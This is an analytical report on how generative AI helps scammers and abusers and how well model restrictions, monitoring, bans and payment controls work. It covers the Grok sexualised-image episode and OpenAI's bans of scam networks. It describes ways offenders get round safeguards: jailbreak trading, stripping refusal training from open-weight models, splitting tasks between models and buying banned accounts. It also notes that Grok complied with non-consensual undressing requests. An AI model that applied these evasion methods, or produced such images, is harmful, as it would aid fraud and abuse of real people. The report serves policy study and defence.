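The increase in reports could have other causes. The address data start only 11 months before the release, so they include no earlier December for comparison, and the model can't separate a new trend from a seasonal one. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which may have given scammers a good story and made investors more likely to report them. Luu and Samuel's results held up after controlling for the price of Bitcoin, but that control wouldn't capture a change in how worried people were. Either website could also have gained users, and more users would file more reports even if crime stayed the same.

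The suddenness of the jump is another reason for doubt. Offenders would have needed to find ChatGPT, work out what it was good for and change how they operated within a few weeks. On Dread, nobody in the execution community mentioned AI for 18 months, though cryptocurrency scammers are a different group and may have moved faster. Still, a gradual increase over 2023 would have been easier to attribute to AI.

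A comparison group would help a great deal. If scams that rely on written persuasion had jumped while thefts that involve no conversation stayed flat, seasonal effects and growth in reporting could not easily explain the difference. Luu and Samuel note that a control series can rule out alternative explanations, but their models don't include one. Their results fit several other explanations about as well as they fit the view that generative AI increased cybercrime.

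### Better than what?

Experiments can measure uplift directly, because the researchers choose what to compare the AI with. The answer depends heavily on that choice.

The spear-phishing trial by Heiding and colleagues in 2024 is a clear example. It had 101 participants, and 54% of those who received an email that AI had researched and written without human help clicked on the link. Emails from human experts did exactly as well, while generic phishing emails got clicks from only 12%. Compared with an expert, then, the AI added no clicks and merely saved labour. Compared with a generic email, it more than quadrupled them. A gang that already employs good writers would get cheaper emails from this system, whereas an amateur would get better ones. (Current models are much more capable than those in the trial, so they may now beat the experts too.)

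*Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports a week-long blinded trial resembling a romance scam, in which participants exchanged messages with human operators and an AI agent. They trusted the AI agent more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% for the human operators. The result matters because building trust is most of what staff in scam compounds do.

It is less clear how much more money AI would bring in. Agreeing to a request in a study is a much smaller step than sending a stranger your savings. In the compounds, senior staff usually take over for that step. An AI that wins trust more often would pass more people on to them, but some of the extra people might be more cautious and drop out when they hear about the investment. The trial provides evidence of a substantial improvement in building trust, but it does not establish that losses would rise by the same factor.

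Goldstein and Sastry explain that better evidence is hard to get because the most informative experiment, giving a real criminal group access to a model and observing what happens, would be unethical. Researchers can sometimes test a harmless version instead. Goldstein and Sastry describe one such experiment, in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often.

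On quality alone, that is a slightly negative uplift. But someone trying to fake a wave of public opinion would accept a few percent fewer replies if the letters cost almost nothing to write. A test that only measures whether AI content is more convincing than human content can therefore miss the main reason to use it.

Widespread use of AI doesn't prove a large uplift, because offenders, like other businesses, adopt tools for small savings. Even if AI wrote every spam email, that wouldn't show that spam had become more profitable.

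The alternatives also change over time. A scammer who lost access to ChatGPT in 2022 would have had to go back to older tools, but today could switch to another model. One company can take away only the uplift from its own model, which could therefore shrink towards zero even as the uplift from generative AI as a whole keeps growing.

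## How do restrictions on models work, and what can they not see?

A company that wants to keep its own model from making fraud and abuse easier can act at several points. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) distinguish control of the training data, changes to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and guardrails around the finished system. The company can also decide who may use the model and whether to release it at all. Each restriction relies on different information, which largely determines what it can catch.

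| Restriction | When it acts | What the company has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Removing training data | Before the model exists | The subject of the data |
| Training the model to refuse | When the model answers | The conversation |
| Filters | Just before or after the model answers | The request or the output |
| Account monitoring and bans | After some use | Everything the account has requested |
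| Identity checks and tiered access | Before the user gets access | Who the user is |
| Consent checks for voice cloning | Before the tool makes the clone | Whether the speaker agrees |
| Watermarks | After the content leaves the tool | Which model made it |
| Delaying or withholding release | Before the public gets access | Tests of the model and its guardrails |

### How each restriction works

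Developers teach a model to refuse by training it further on examples of good responses to irresponsible requests, or on scores that people or other AI models give its answers. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained to reject requests for cyberattack instructions. This training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and it can fail against a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

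Filters are separate programs that check the user's request, the model's output or both. Early filters were crude. For example, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) noted in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused the prompt "Joe Biden announcing his campaign, wearing a funny hat". Filters also help companies monitor accounts. If a filter keeps blocking the same user, the company can warn them, reduce their access or ban their account.

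Identity checks follow the "know your customer" rules that banks use against money laundering. An AI company could compare new users with lists of known scammers, or reserve its riskier tools for people who have verified their identity (tiered access). These checks work only if users reach the model through the company's own servers.

A consent check is meant to confirm that the person being imitated has agreed, rather than to vet the user. For example, a voice-cloning service can choose a random sentence, ask the speaker to read it aloud, and compare that recording with the sample it is about to clone. Someone who has only an old recording of their victim should fail the check.

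A watermark is a hidden signal in a model's output. For text, the developer makes the model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find in a long enough passage. Watermarks help only if somebody checks for them, because they don't stop anyone from generating anything. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) cites Harvard research that found a determined attacker can remove watermarks. The paper adds that a sexual deepfake harms the person it depicts even if everyone knows it is fake.

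Labeling AI-generated content would do little against scam emails, because so many honest people now use AI to write emails, but it would do more against investment scams that depend on people believing a video. Detecting AI text is even harder without a watermark. OpenAI's 2023 detector caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, according to Anderljung and Hazell.

The bluntest restriction is to hold a model back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that his company, Anthropic, had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers, filters of the kind described above. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he explains that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that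 we believe more capable models require".

In a separate decision, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Amodei's examples of misuse are cyberattacks and biological weapons, not scams. A pause on release keeps new capabilities from scammers for a while, but they can still use every model already on the market. The pause may help more by giving banks and platforms time to prepare, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an "adaptation buffer".

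### Few developers, billions of users

The best argument for restricting models is that rules for their developers have to reach only a few companies, which are easy to find. Miotti and Wasil, who work for the campaign group Control AI, describe a supply chain for deepfakes that starts with a handful of model developers. A larger number of companies offer the models and the computing power to run them, and at the end of the chain are billions of people who could make a deepfake.

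In January 2024, more than 100 deepfakes of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, circulated on social media. One showed a fake BBC report that steered viewers towards an investment platform. The group responsible spent over $15,000 promoting the videos on Facebook and may have reached 400,000 people. Researchers had caught the same group running another deepfake investment scam only months earlier. Facebook could remove each advertisement, but usually after people had seen it. The videos would not have appeared on Facebook or anywhere else if the scammers had been unable to make them.

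A model's refusal also protects people on every channel at once. A spam filter protects people's email but not their phones, and a check on advertisers doesn't help someone who gets a WhatsApp message. Restricting the model protects people whose bank is careless or who use a badly moderated website, too.

Miotti and Wasil would make developers and providers liable if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes. They cite as a precedent the requirement that manufacturers ensure GPS chips stop working above certain speeds, so that nobody can use them to guide weapons.

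But a choke point has to be hard to replace as well as narrow. OpenAI can watch how people use DALL-E and withdraw their access, but the makers of DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program that users download, can do neither. A scammer needs only one good tool, so strict rules at several companies may achieve little if another gives away something similar. Miotti and Wasil want the law to require providers to keep such tools on their own servers, although they accept that nobody can withdraw software that people have already downloaded.

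### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell divide the path from an AI system to harm into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. First, an offender obtains the capabilities they need. Then the misuse causes harm, for example when people see a fake video. Finally, others respond by punishing the offender or compensating victims.

Their first stage is broader than supply-side intervention because it includes capabilities unrelated to AI. For example, a propagandist needs social media accounts as well as text, so Anderljung and Hazell count identity checks on those accounts as a capability measure. Under the definitions used so far, these checks are a delivery control.

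Measures early in the chain tend to be blunter, because nobody yet knows what the user will do with the output. Almost every attempt to stop misuse also gets in the way of honest use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and suggest judging a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

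targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

(One sentence in the paper inverts the ratio for targetedness, but the paper's equation uses the version given here.) The product is the harm prevented divided by the value lost from honest use, so a restriction is worthwhile if the product is above 1.

Suppose a model receives 100,000 honest requests for persuasive emails, each worth $1 to the user, and 100 requests from scammers, each leading to $200 of harm. A filter blocks 60% of the scammers' requests and 10% of the honest ones. Most of the blocked scammers switch to another tool, so blocking a request prevents only 10% of its harm on average. Honest users are more likely to give up, so on average they lose half the value of a blocked request.

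The value ratio of 0.2 multiplied by the targetedness ratio of 1.2 gives 0.24. The filter prevents $1,200 of harm and costs honest users $5,000. It is worth having only if it can distinguish the two kinds of email. If it blocked only 1% of honest requests, for example, the cost would fall to $500 and the result would rise to 2.4.

Anderljung and Hazell doubt that restricting models could prevent spear phishing (phishing emails written for a particular person). They point out that the text may look just like marketing, and that a motivated offender could retrain a model to produce it anyway. They still favour logging suspicious requests and investigating users who keep making them, but they suspect that the most effective defences act after the text has been generated. For example, a mail system can flag an address that closely resembles that of one of the recipient's contacts, whether or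 not AI wrote the email.

The paper concedes this even though it argues for restricting capabilities. Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions are most justified when misuse would do enormous harm, when later measures are inadequate, and when the restriction barely affects honest users. A tool for designing toxins fits the first two conditions much better than a tool for writing emails does.

### The missing-context argument

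*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a more general case against relying on the model. Suppose a user asks for an email telling a colleague that a project deadline is close and that they need to open the attached file. A manager or a hacker might send exactly this email. The hacker's version is malicious because of the attachment, which the model never receives. Making a model refuse to write phishing emails would therefore require making it refuse to write emails at all.

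Developers could, in principle, fix a jailbreak, but the offender doesn't need one here because the request breaks no rule. Even a more intelligent model couldn't tell phishing from marketing if it still lacked the information to do so. Changing how strict the model is would only reduce the amount of phishing it lets through by blocking more marketing.

Disinformation is also hard to stop by restricting models, because it can mislead without being false. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy which found that true but misleading information on social media had 50 times the impact of false information. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could summarise a real news story for a propagandist, who would then add the misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and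 lists of malicious links in the case of phishing.

A scam is hardest to recognise when an offender asks the model for only one piece of it. The Cambodian network that OpenAI banned asked for much more, including dating personas, passport images and a fake trading screen, and it is hard to think of an honest project that needs all three. Offenders can hide their purpose by giving the model less of the job, but then a person has to do the rest, which loses some of the labour savings that made AI attractive.

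This limitation on the argument matters more now than it did in 2024 because models increasingly work as agents that carry out many steps of a task. An offender who asks an agent to build the fake login page as well as write the email gives it context that the email request alone would lack.

### Three requests

How much context is missing also depends on what the user asks for.

| Request | What it reveals | What is missing | What a blanket refusal would block |
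|---|---|---|---|
| A sales email | A wish to persuade | Whether the offer is genuine | Ordinary marketing |
| A clone of a named person's voice | Whose voice it is | Whether that person agreed | All cloning of real voices, including with consent |
| A thousand reviews of one product | The quantity | Whether any reviewer bought it | A few unusual projects, such as test data for an online shop |

Narayanan and Kapoor have the sales email in mind, and they seem to be right about it. A model could refuse a request to pose as a bank, but a fraudulent investment offer can read just like a real one. Refusing to write either would make the model useless for a common and legitimate job.

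In the voice clone case, the missing information is consent, which the service can ask for. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a similar case in a footnote. They originally listed sexual images made without consent as an exception to their argument, but withdrew the example because a model can't know whether the person consented, so it can only refuse all sexual images. They add that many developers reasonably accept this restriction, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

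For a voice-cloning service, a consent check is better than refusing everyone because it lets people clone their own voices. But it can also block someone who has lost their voice to illness and wants to recreate it from old recordings, because they can't read out the new sentence the check requires. The service could handle such cases by hand. Parody would be harder to accommodate, since the target is unlikely to cooperate.

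When a seller asks a model for a thousand reviews, the number reveals the fraud, because no honest customer needs that many. Refusing would do honest users very little harm. But the seller could ask for one review at a time, and each request would look like it came from a customer who wanted help with the wording. The evidence of fraud would then be spread over a thousand conversations.

These differences support Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe agrees with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objects to their blanket claim. He thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model and sometimes at the surrounding system or the place where people use it, so a general rule against either is unhelpful.

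The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they say that training models to behave well isn't useless. The remaining disagreement is largely about what share of requests resemble the voice clone rather than the sales email. Much of the known use of models in fraud is translation and everyday conversation, which are like the sales email. Fake identity documents and imitations of real people are better targets for refusal.

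### What a whole account reveals

Monitoring an account provides some of the context that a single request lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor consider monitoring much easier than building safety into the model. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests together, take time to decide, and use an attack that has already happened as evidence of the user's intent. The risk of a ban or prosecution may also deter some people.

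A Russian influence operation in Latin America shows how much requests for things other than campaign content can matter. The operators ran a self-styled research centre through a fake persona called Mia Clark. OpenAI banned their accounts in October 2026, but in most cases it had not seen them use its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They mainly used the models to write reports on their work for an unknown superior. A propaganda filter could easily have missed these reports, although they described the operation from the inside.

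The Cambodian accounts contained similar evidence. Members of the network drafted internal notices and translated conversations between staff, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026). Translating a staff notice is harmless by itself but looks suspicious next to a fake dating profile. OpenAI also found the same pattern of fraud across users with different cover stories, which no check on a single conversation could have revealed.

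One suspicious output can also lead investigators to the rest of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts. The inquiry led to a website of copied and misattributed academic work, and to an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

However, monitoring usually catches misuse after some of it has taken place, and it requires a company to examine what its users write, which raises privacy concerns. A company also sees only its own service. If an offender writes messages with one model and makes images with another, each company sees only part of the scheme, and neither can see whether a victim has paid. WhatsApp's tip about the Cambodian network was useful because WhatsApp had information about the messages' delivery, while OpenAI could see how people had produced them.

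Bans and identity checks also depend on recognising people who try to hide their identity or location. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, but the operators behind Mia Clark used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. After banning the Cambodian accounts, OpenAI also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. This makes returning harder, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

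In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that AI companies published too little for outsiders to judge how well their monitoring worked, and called for transparency reports. But Anderljung and Hazell warn that monitoring is often most effective when its details stay secret, just as speed cameras work better when drivers don't know where they are. Companies could partly satisfy both concerns by publishing how many offenders they miss in tests without explaining how they catch the others.

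### Models that nobody monitors

With an open-weight model, the developer has no user accounts to watch or ban. Users can often switch off filters by changing a few lines of code. They can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Clifford cites a study that did this to several of Meta's Llama models for less than $200.

Writers for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University point out that this also weakens restrictions on other companies' models, since offenders can switch. How much they lose by switching depends on how much better the best restricted model is than the best unrestricted one at the task. The difference may be large for hacking a well-defended bank, but it is probably close to zero for writing a polite message in fluent English.

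Removing training data is more promising, because a downloaded model can't easily use knowledge it never acquired. Research from 2025, cited in a Knight Institute publication, suggests that this can be highly effective in open-weight models for certain kinds of harm. This method suits specialised knowledge that most users never need. Stability AI similarly removed sexual images from the training data for its downloadable image model, Stable Diffusion 2.0. But to stop a model from writing scam emails, a developer would have to remove the ordinary emails that scammers imitate, and the model would then be bad at writing honest ones.

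## Have restrictions on models reduced fraud and abuse?

Restrictions on AI models have probably hindered unskilled offenders, but there seems to be no study showing that these restrictions reduced victims' losses. Most of the evidence is about earlier steps, such as how hard it is for offenders to get past a refusal and what they do after a ban.

### What offenders complain about

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied how members of cybercrime forums used generative AI. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. The team read more than 3,200 of these closely, and one researcher went through over 20,000 further discussions. They later read 575 threads from a second sample, which ran to July 2026.

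The title names two possible futures. In the "stand-alone complex", one person uses AI to automate the work of a criminal gang. In "vibercrime", AI coding assistants bring more beginners into cybercrime, which otherwise works much as before. Hughes and colleagues found only slight evidence of either. Offenders had adopted AI most readily for activities that already relied on automation, such as filling spam websites with text, running social media bots and chatting to the targets of romance scams. Beginners who tried to write hacking tools with AI usually got further with ready-made scripts. These findings fit the Dread study, in which AI was rarely mentioned outside the hacking community.

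For a while, sellers advertised chatbots built for crime, such as WormGPT, which supposedly had no guardrails. Forum members asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product, which ran on an existing open-weight model, eventually admitted that a jailbroken ChatGPT would work as well or better. Interest in these chatbots has declined since early 2024.

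These offenders could get an unrestricted chatbot, and it didn't help them much, which suggests that guardrails may not be the main thing holding them back. But the chatbot was much weaker than the best restricted models, so we can't tell from this what they would do with an unrestricted version of one of those.

Many members tried to jailbreak the mainstream models instead. After late 2024 they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. By 2026 the methods had become more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that AI companies were fairly good at blocking the simple ones. Jailbreaks for downloaded models don't expire, but forum members found that those models were slower and less capable, and that they needed powerful hardware.

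Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add enough cost and trouble to stop many small offenders from working at scale, even though a motivated person can get around them. They compare this to "whack-a-mole" policing of cybercrime, where constant disruption makes the business harder to run even though each takedown looks futile.

In a 2023 advertisement that supports this view, a forum member offered to make a nude image of any woman for $1, or 90 images for $75. If mainstream tools had done this for anyone who asked, the seller would have had few customers. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time to measure how well guardrails work. A rising price would suggest that the guardrails had become harder to bypass, though it could also mean that demand had grown.

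The forums may make guardrails look more effective than they are, because someone with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it quiet. Publicity gets jailbreaks fixed. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would normally produce guides, tools and paid services, and they found very few.

Other factors also held these businesses back. People who ran spam websites blamed their falling income partly on Google's AI summaries. Romance scammers thought their targets had become warier and that some now preferred talking to chatbots. A few advised each other to advertise a real woman and charge more for her. Such saturation could limit growth even if every model answered every request. Hughes and colleagues had no comparison group of offenders with unrestricted access to a top model, so they can't say how much guardrails limited these businesses.

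Guardrails also frustrate only the people whose requests they block. A scammer who wants a message translated doesn't need a jailbreak, so has no reason to complain. Hughes and colleagues looked only at forums that anyone can join, and they suspect that commercial fraud using cloned voices or faked video takes place in more professional groups. Like the Dread study, theirs therefore mostly misses the scam compounds.

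### What happens after a ban

AI companies can see some misuse that doesn't appear on the forums. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks the company banned over three months, which probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. A centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. One Cambodian operation pasted in what appeared to be messages from its targets and asked the model to continue the conversation in character.

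Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that the models refused when these users made clearly malicious requests, according to Scripps News. The scammers could still have gotten a good deal of help, because little of a scam looks clearly malicious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and sound less obviously non-native. A ban removes that help with wording, at least until the scammer finds another tool.

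One ban can affect several kinds of fraud. The Cambodian network that OpenAI disrupted in 2026 ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams, and OpenAI notes that organised groups rarely stick to one type. TechRadar reports that OpenAI found evidence of hundreds of victims who had lost thousands of dollars. The network was therefore worth stopping, but these losses don't show whether the ban stopped it.

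According to OpenAI, large scam centres often try to start again after being disrupted, and change some of their behaviour to avoid detection. If a banned user doesn't come back, they may have given up, opened a better-disguised account, moved to another company's model or returned to Google Translate. OpenAI can't tell from its own records which of these happened. Its reports show that it can find scammers and that those scammers found ChatGPT useful enough to keep using, but not how many gave up.

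In one case, largely by luck, OpenAI saw how scammers responded to a ban, because a Cambodian operation had sent one of its cold text messages to an OpenAI investigator. After WhatsApp banned the operation's fake investment groups, the scammers tried to keep the same victims by telling targets, including the investigator, that a competitor had falsely reported them.

Losing a chatbot account might matter less to a scammer than losing those groups, as a rough calculation suggests. The invented AI-run scam earned $7,600 from a mailing. If replacing a banned account costs $200 in fees and lost time (also an invented figure), the AI company would have to ban the scammer 38 times during one mailing to wipe out the profit. A messaging ban can cut the scammer off from people who were about to pay, and they are much more expensive to replace than an account.

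Banning users also stops the provider from seeing what they do. TechRadar reported that the Cambodian accounts contained records of workers' debts and fines, and that some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could pass this evidence to the authorities because the network was using its servers. If a network moves to a downloaded model, the provider no longer sees such evidence. Hughes and colleagues similarly point out that police can watch offenders on mainstream chatbots.

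OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT helps people identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. ChatGPT could still assist more fraud than it prevents, because a scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people, while a person who checks a message protects one potential victim. Any scammers OpenAI fails to recognise also make the ratio look better than it is.

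### The Grok episode

Sexualised images of real people are a more direct test of restrictions than scams. The image itself harms the person it depicts, so fewer images mean less harm, unless people make them elsewhere.

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owns the social network X. After an update in December 2025, anyone on X could reply to a photo and ask Grok's public account to edit it, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Users asked it to undress women and put them in bikinis. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that simple, direct requests worked, so users didn't need a jailbreak.

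Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok's output on X rose from 311,762 images in the nine days before that date to more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on it. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated about three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

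X restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ). About a week later, it announced that Grok's public account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured what still got past these restrictions in February and March.

| Dates | Measure | Result | Source |
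|---|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | All images Grok posted on X | 311,762 | Conger and colleagues |
| 31 December – 8 January | All images Grok posted on X | More than 4.4 million | Conger and colleagues |
| 25 December – 1 January | Share of images with people in minimal clothing | 53% | AI Forensics |
| 13–14 January | Share of images with people in minimal clothing | Below 10% | AI Forensics |
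| 19 February – 27 March | Share of image conversations in which Grok met a request to sexualise a real person | About 3% | Fontana and colleagues |

The most useful comparison is by AI Forensics, which found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from 53% to under 10%. If Grok had kept posting as many images as before, the number of such images would have fallen by more than 80%. Conger and colleagues report that the total number of images also fell significantly, so the actual drop was probably larger.

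It is harder to say which restriction was responsible. AI Forensics took its second measurement after the paywall was in place, and at about the time X announced the ban on revealing clothing or slightly earlier. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the paywall, so it could have cut volume by up to 78% if nobody else subscribed. But a paywall wouldn't obviously change what share of the remaining images were sexual. X may have switched on filters before it announced them, as AI Forensics suspects, or paying users may have asked for different things. The craze may also have been fading on its own.

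The figure of about 3% doesn't continue the same trend, because Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. They found 1,526 such conversations among the 50,041 image conversations they could analyse. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they don't know whether this kind of abuse had gone up or down. It continued throughout the five weeks, and on one day the share was slightly above 6%.

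Many of the requests that got through would look fairly ordinary without the photo. Users asked for a different outfit, a more transparent fabric or another pose, often in several steps. A filter that checks only for nudity or explicit words would miss many of these requests. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation, including the original photo, before Grok posts anything.

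Bans might also have helped. Only 839 users were behind the confirmed cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. Banning those nine would have prevented about 300 cases if they didn't return under other names.

### The app next door

The restrictions on X didn't cover Grok's own website and app. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the app still let people make images without a subscription. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity.

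After X announced new curbs on Grok, nine reporters tested it with ordinary photos of themselves. It still produced sexualised images, even when they warned it that the subjects did not consent, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). In the first round of tests, on 14–16 January, Grok met 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua's *Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people without their consent*. In 17 of those cases, a reporter had told it that the image would be used to humiliate the person. These requests gave the model context about the harm that a request for an ordinary-looking sales email does not.

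X had therefore stopped Grok from posting many of these images in public without stopping xAI's other services from making them. Fontana and colleagues explain that someone who wanted such an image used to need one tool to make it and a separate place to publish it, whereas Grok did both. Restricting Grok's public account blocked both functions there at once. By the definitions used here, this was partly a supply-side intervention and partly a delivery control, and the figures can't show how much each contributed.

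Blocking public posts was still worthwhile, because the posts humiliated people in front of anyone reading the thread and such images can be hard to remove afterwards. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but promptly removed images reported for copyright infringement.

Nobody seems to have counted the images people made privately before and after the restrictions, so the effect on the total is unknown. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* suggests that sexualised deepfakes remained a problem on Grok's own services well beyond January.

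*Grok’d*, a study by the investigative non-profit CIR, compares Grok with ChatGPT and Google's image tool Nano Banana, which had stronger safeguards and were "far less visibly abused at scale". CIR takes this as a sign that even basic safeguards can work. The comparison is suggestive, but ChatGPT and Nano Banana, unlike Grok, don't automatically post their images on a social network, so abuse of them would be less visible even if it were just as common.

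The episode is better evidence about casual abuse than about organised fraud. Many of the people who used Grok this way probably did so because it was free, easy and suddenly popular. Most would presumably not have bothered if they had needed to pay $1 an image and message a stranger on a crime forum. A scam compound has staff to pay and conversations with targets already under way, so it has much more reason to look for another tool.

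### Switching models and buying accounts

Offenders who lose access to a model can buy it again. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in accounts on the main chatbot services, along with requests for help in evading bans. Some buyers only wanted a cheaper subscription or had run into usage limits. By 2026, many of the offers appeared to be scams, often for access to Anthropic's Claude that the seller did not have. These scams make it more expensive to get around a ban, but the AI companies are not responsible for that effect.

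Bans clearly cause scammers some inconvenience, since otherwise nobody would pay to evade them. But the resale trade lets a banned scammer buy another account and get the same uplift from the same model.

Hughes and colleagues cite 2023 research by Lin and others, which examined 212 criminal AI services and found that they relied on only eight underlying systems. Cutting off access to those eight might have temporarily disrupted most of the market. It would probably achieve less now, because offenders have many more capable open-weight models to choose from. Forum members also reported that DeepSeek had lighter guardrails than the American models.

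In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in hacking attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. A weaker model is usually a bigger handicap in hacking than in a scam, so if cheap models are good enough for these attackers, they are very likely good enough for much of a scammer's correspondence.

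Scammers can also move only part of their work to another model. OpenAI notes that offenders may use different models at different stages. A network could keep a mainstream account for staff schedules and translation, which rarely trigger a refusal, and use an open-weight model for the few requests that the mainstream model would refuse. The mainstream company would then see fewer malicious requests and might reasonably think that its guardrails were working.

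### What it would take to link restrictions to losses

Luu and Samuel compared reports of cybercrime before and after the release of ChatGPT, but nobody seems to have published a study of whether victims' losses fell after a model became harder to misuse. Restrictions are rarely easy to study this way because companies introduce them gradually, often without announcing them, and other models remain available.

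The effect of restrictions might be easier to measure for voice cloning. If the main services all introduced strict consent checks in the same month, researchers could compare losses from fake emergency calls with losses from text-only scams. They would still need better data, because the FBI records so little money lost to AI-related "distress" scams that a few large cases could distort the trend in either direction.

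Following individual scam networks would be easier. After OpenAI bans one, WhatsApp may be able to see whether the network's accounts are still messaging people, and banks may be able to see whether linked accounts are still receiving money. OpenAI and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, already share information about scammers. If they also published how many banned networks were still active three months later, outsiders could begin to distinguish scammers who stopped from those who only stopped using ChatGPT.

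## Does cutting off payment stop the trade?

A scammer can replace a banned chatbot account fairly cheaply, but losing the bank that handles customers' payments is a much bigger problem for a business. The best evidence is about illegal online shops that advertised through spam long before generative AI, so some of it may not apply to scams.

### Following an order from the email to the bank

On 27 October 2010, a network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising Viagra. Its link led to a shop with a Russian domain name and a web server in Brazil. The payment page ran on a computer in Turkey, the shop's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the order arrived ten days later from a supplier in Chennai, India.

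*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced this chain for a large share of the world's spam to find the step that would be hardest to replace. The team included several researchers who had infiltrated Storm. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the websites with automated browsers, and grouped pages with similar code. They focused on pharmaceuticals, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software. Links to these goods made up 38% of the total but led to just 45 affiliate programmes, the businesses that run such shops and pay spammers a commission.

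To identify the banks, the researchers attempted 120 orders, using a new prepaid Visa card for each, and the card issuer told them which bank had requested the money. Banks authorised 76 of the payments and completed 56, and all but seven of the completed orders arrived. Only 13 banks were involved. If each programme used the same bank for all its websites, as the purchases suggested, three banks handled payment for over 95% of the spam advertising these goods.

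| What the shop needs | Share held by the largest provider | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40% | Often under $1 |
| Web server | Just over 10% | From about $30 a month |
| Bank that takes card payments | Over 60% | Days or weeks of delay, fees and possibly a large deposit |

Domain names were easier to replace than bank accounts. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of them, but there were about 900 other companies to choose from, and a new name took minutes to buy. There were also thousands of banks, but few would knowingly take on such a risky customer, who also had to satisfy the card network and a payment processor. Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find anyone who would provide an account in less than five days.

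A shop can also lose a lot of money when its account is closed. Banks typically hold back about 10% of a high-risk shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days, in case customers demand refunds. A shop that takes $2 million a month could therefore lose $600,000 to $1.2 million.

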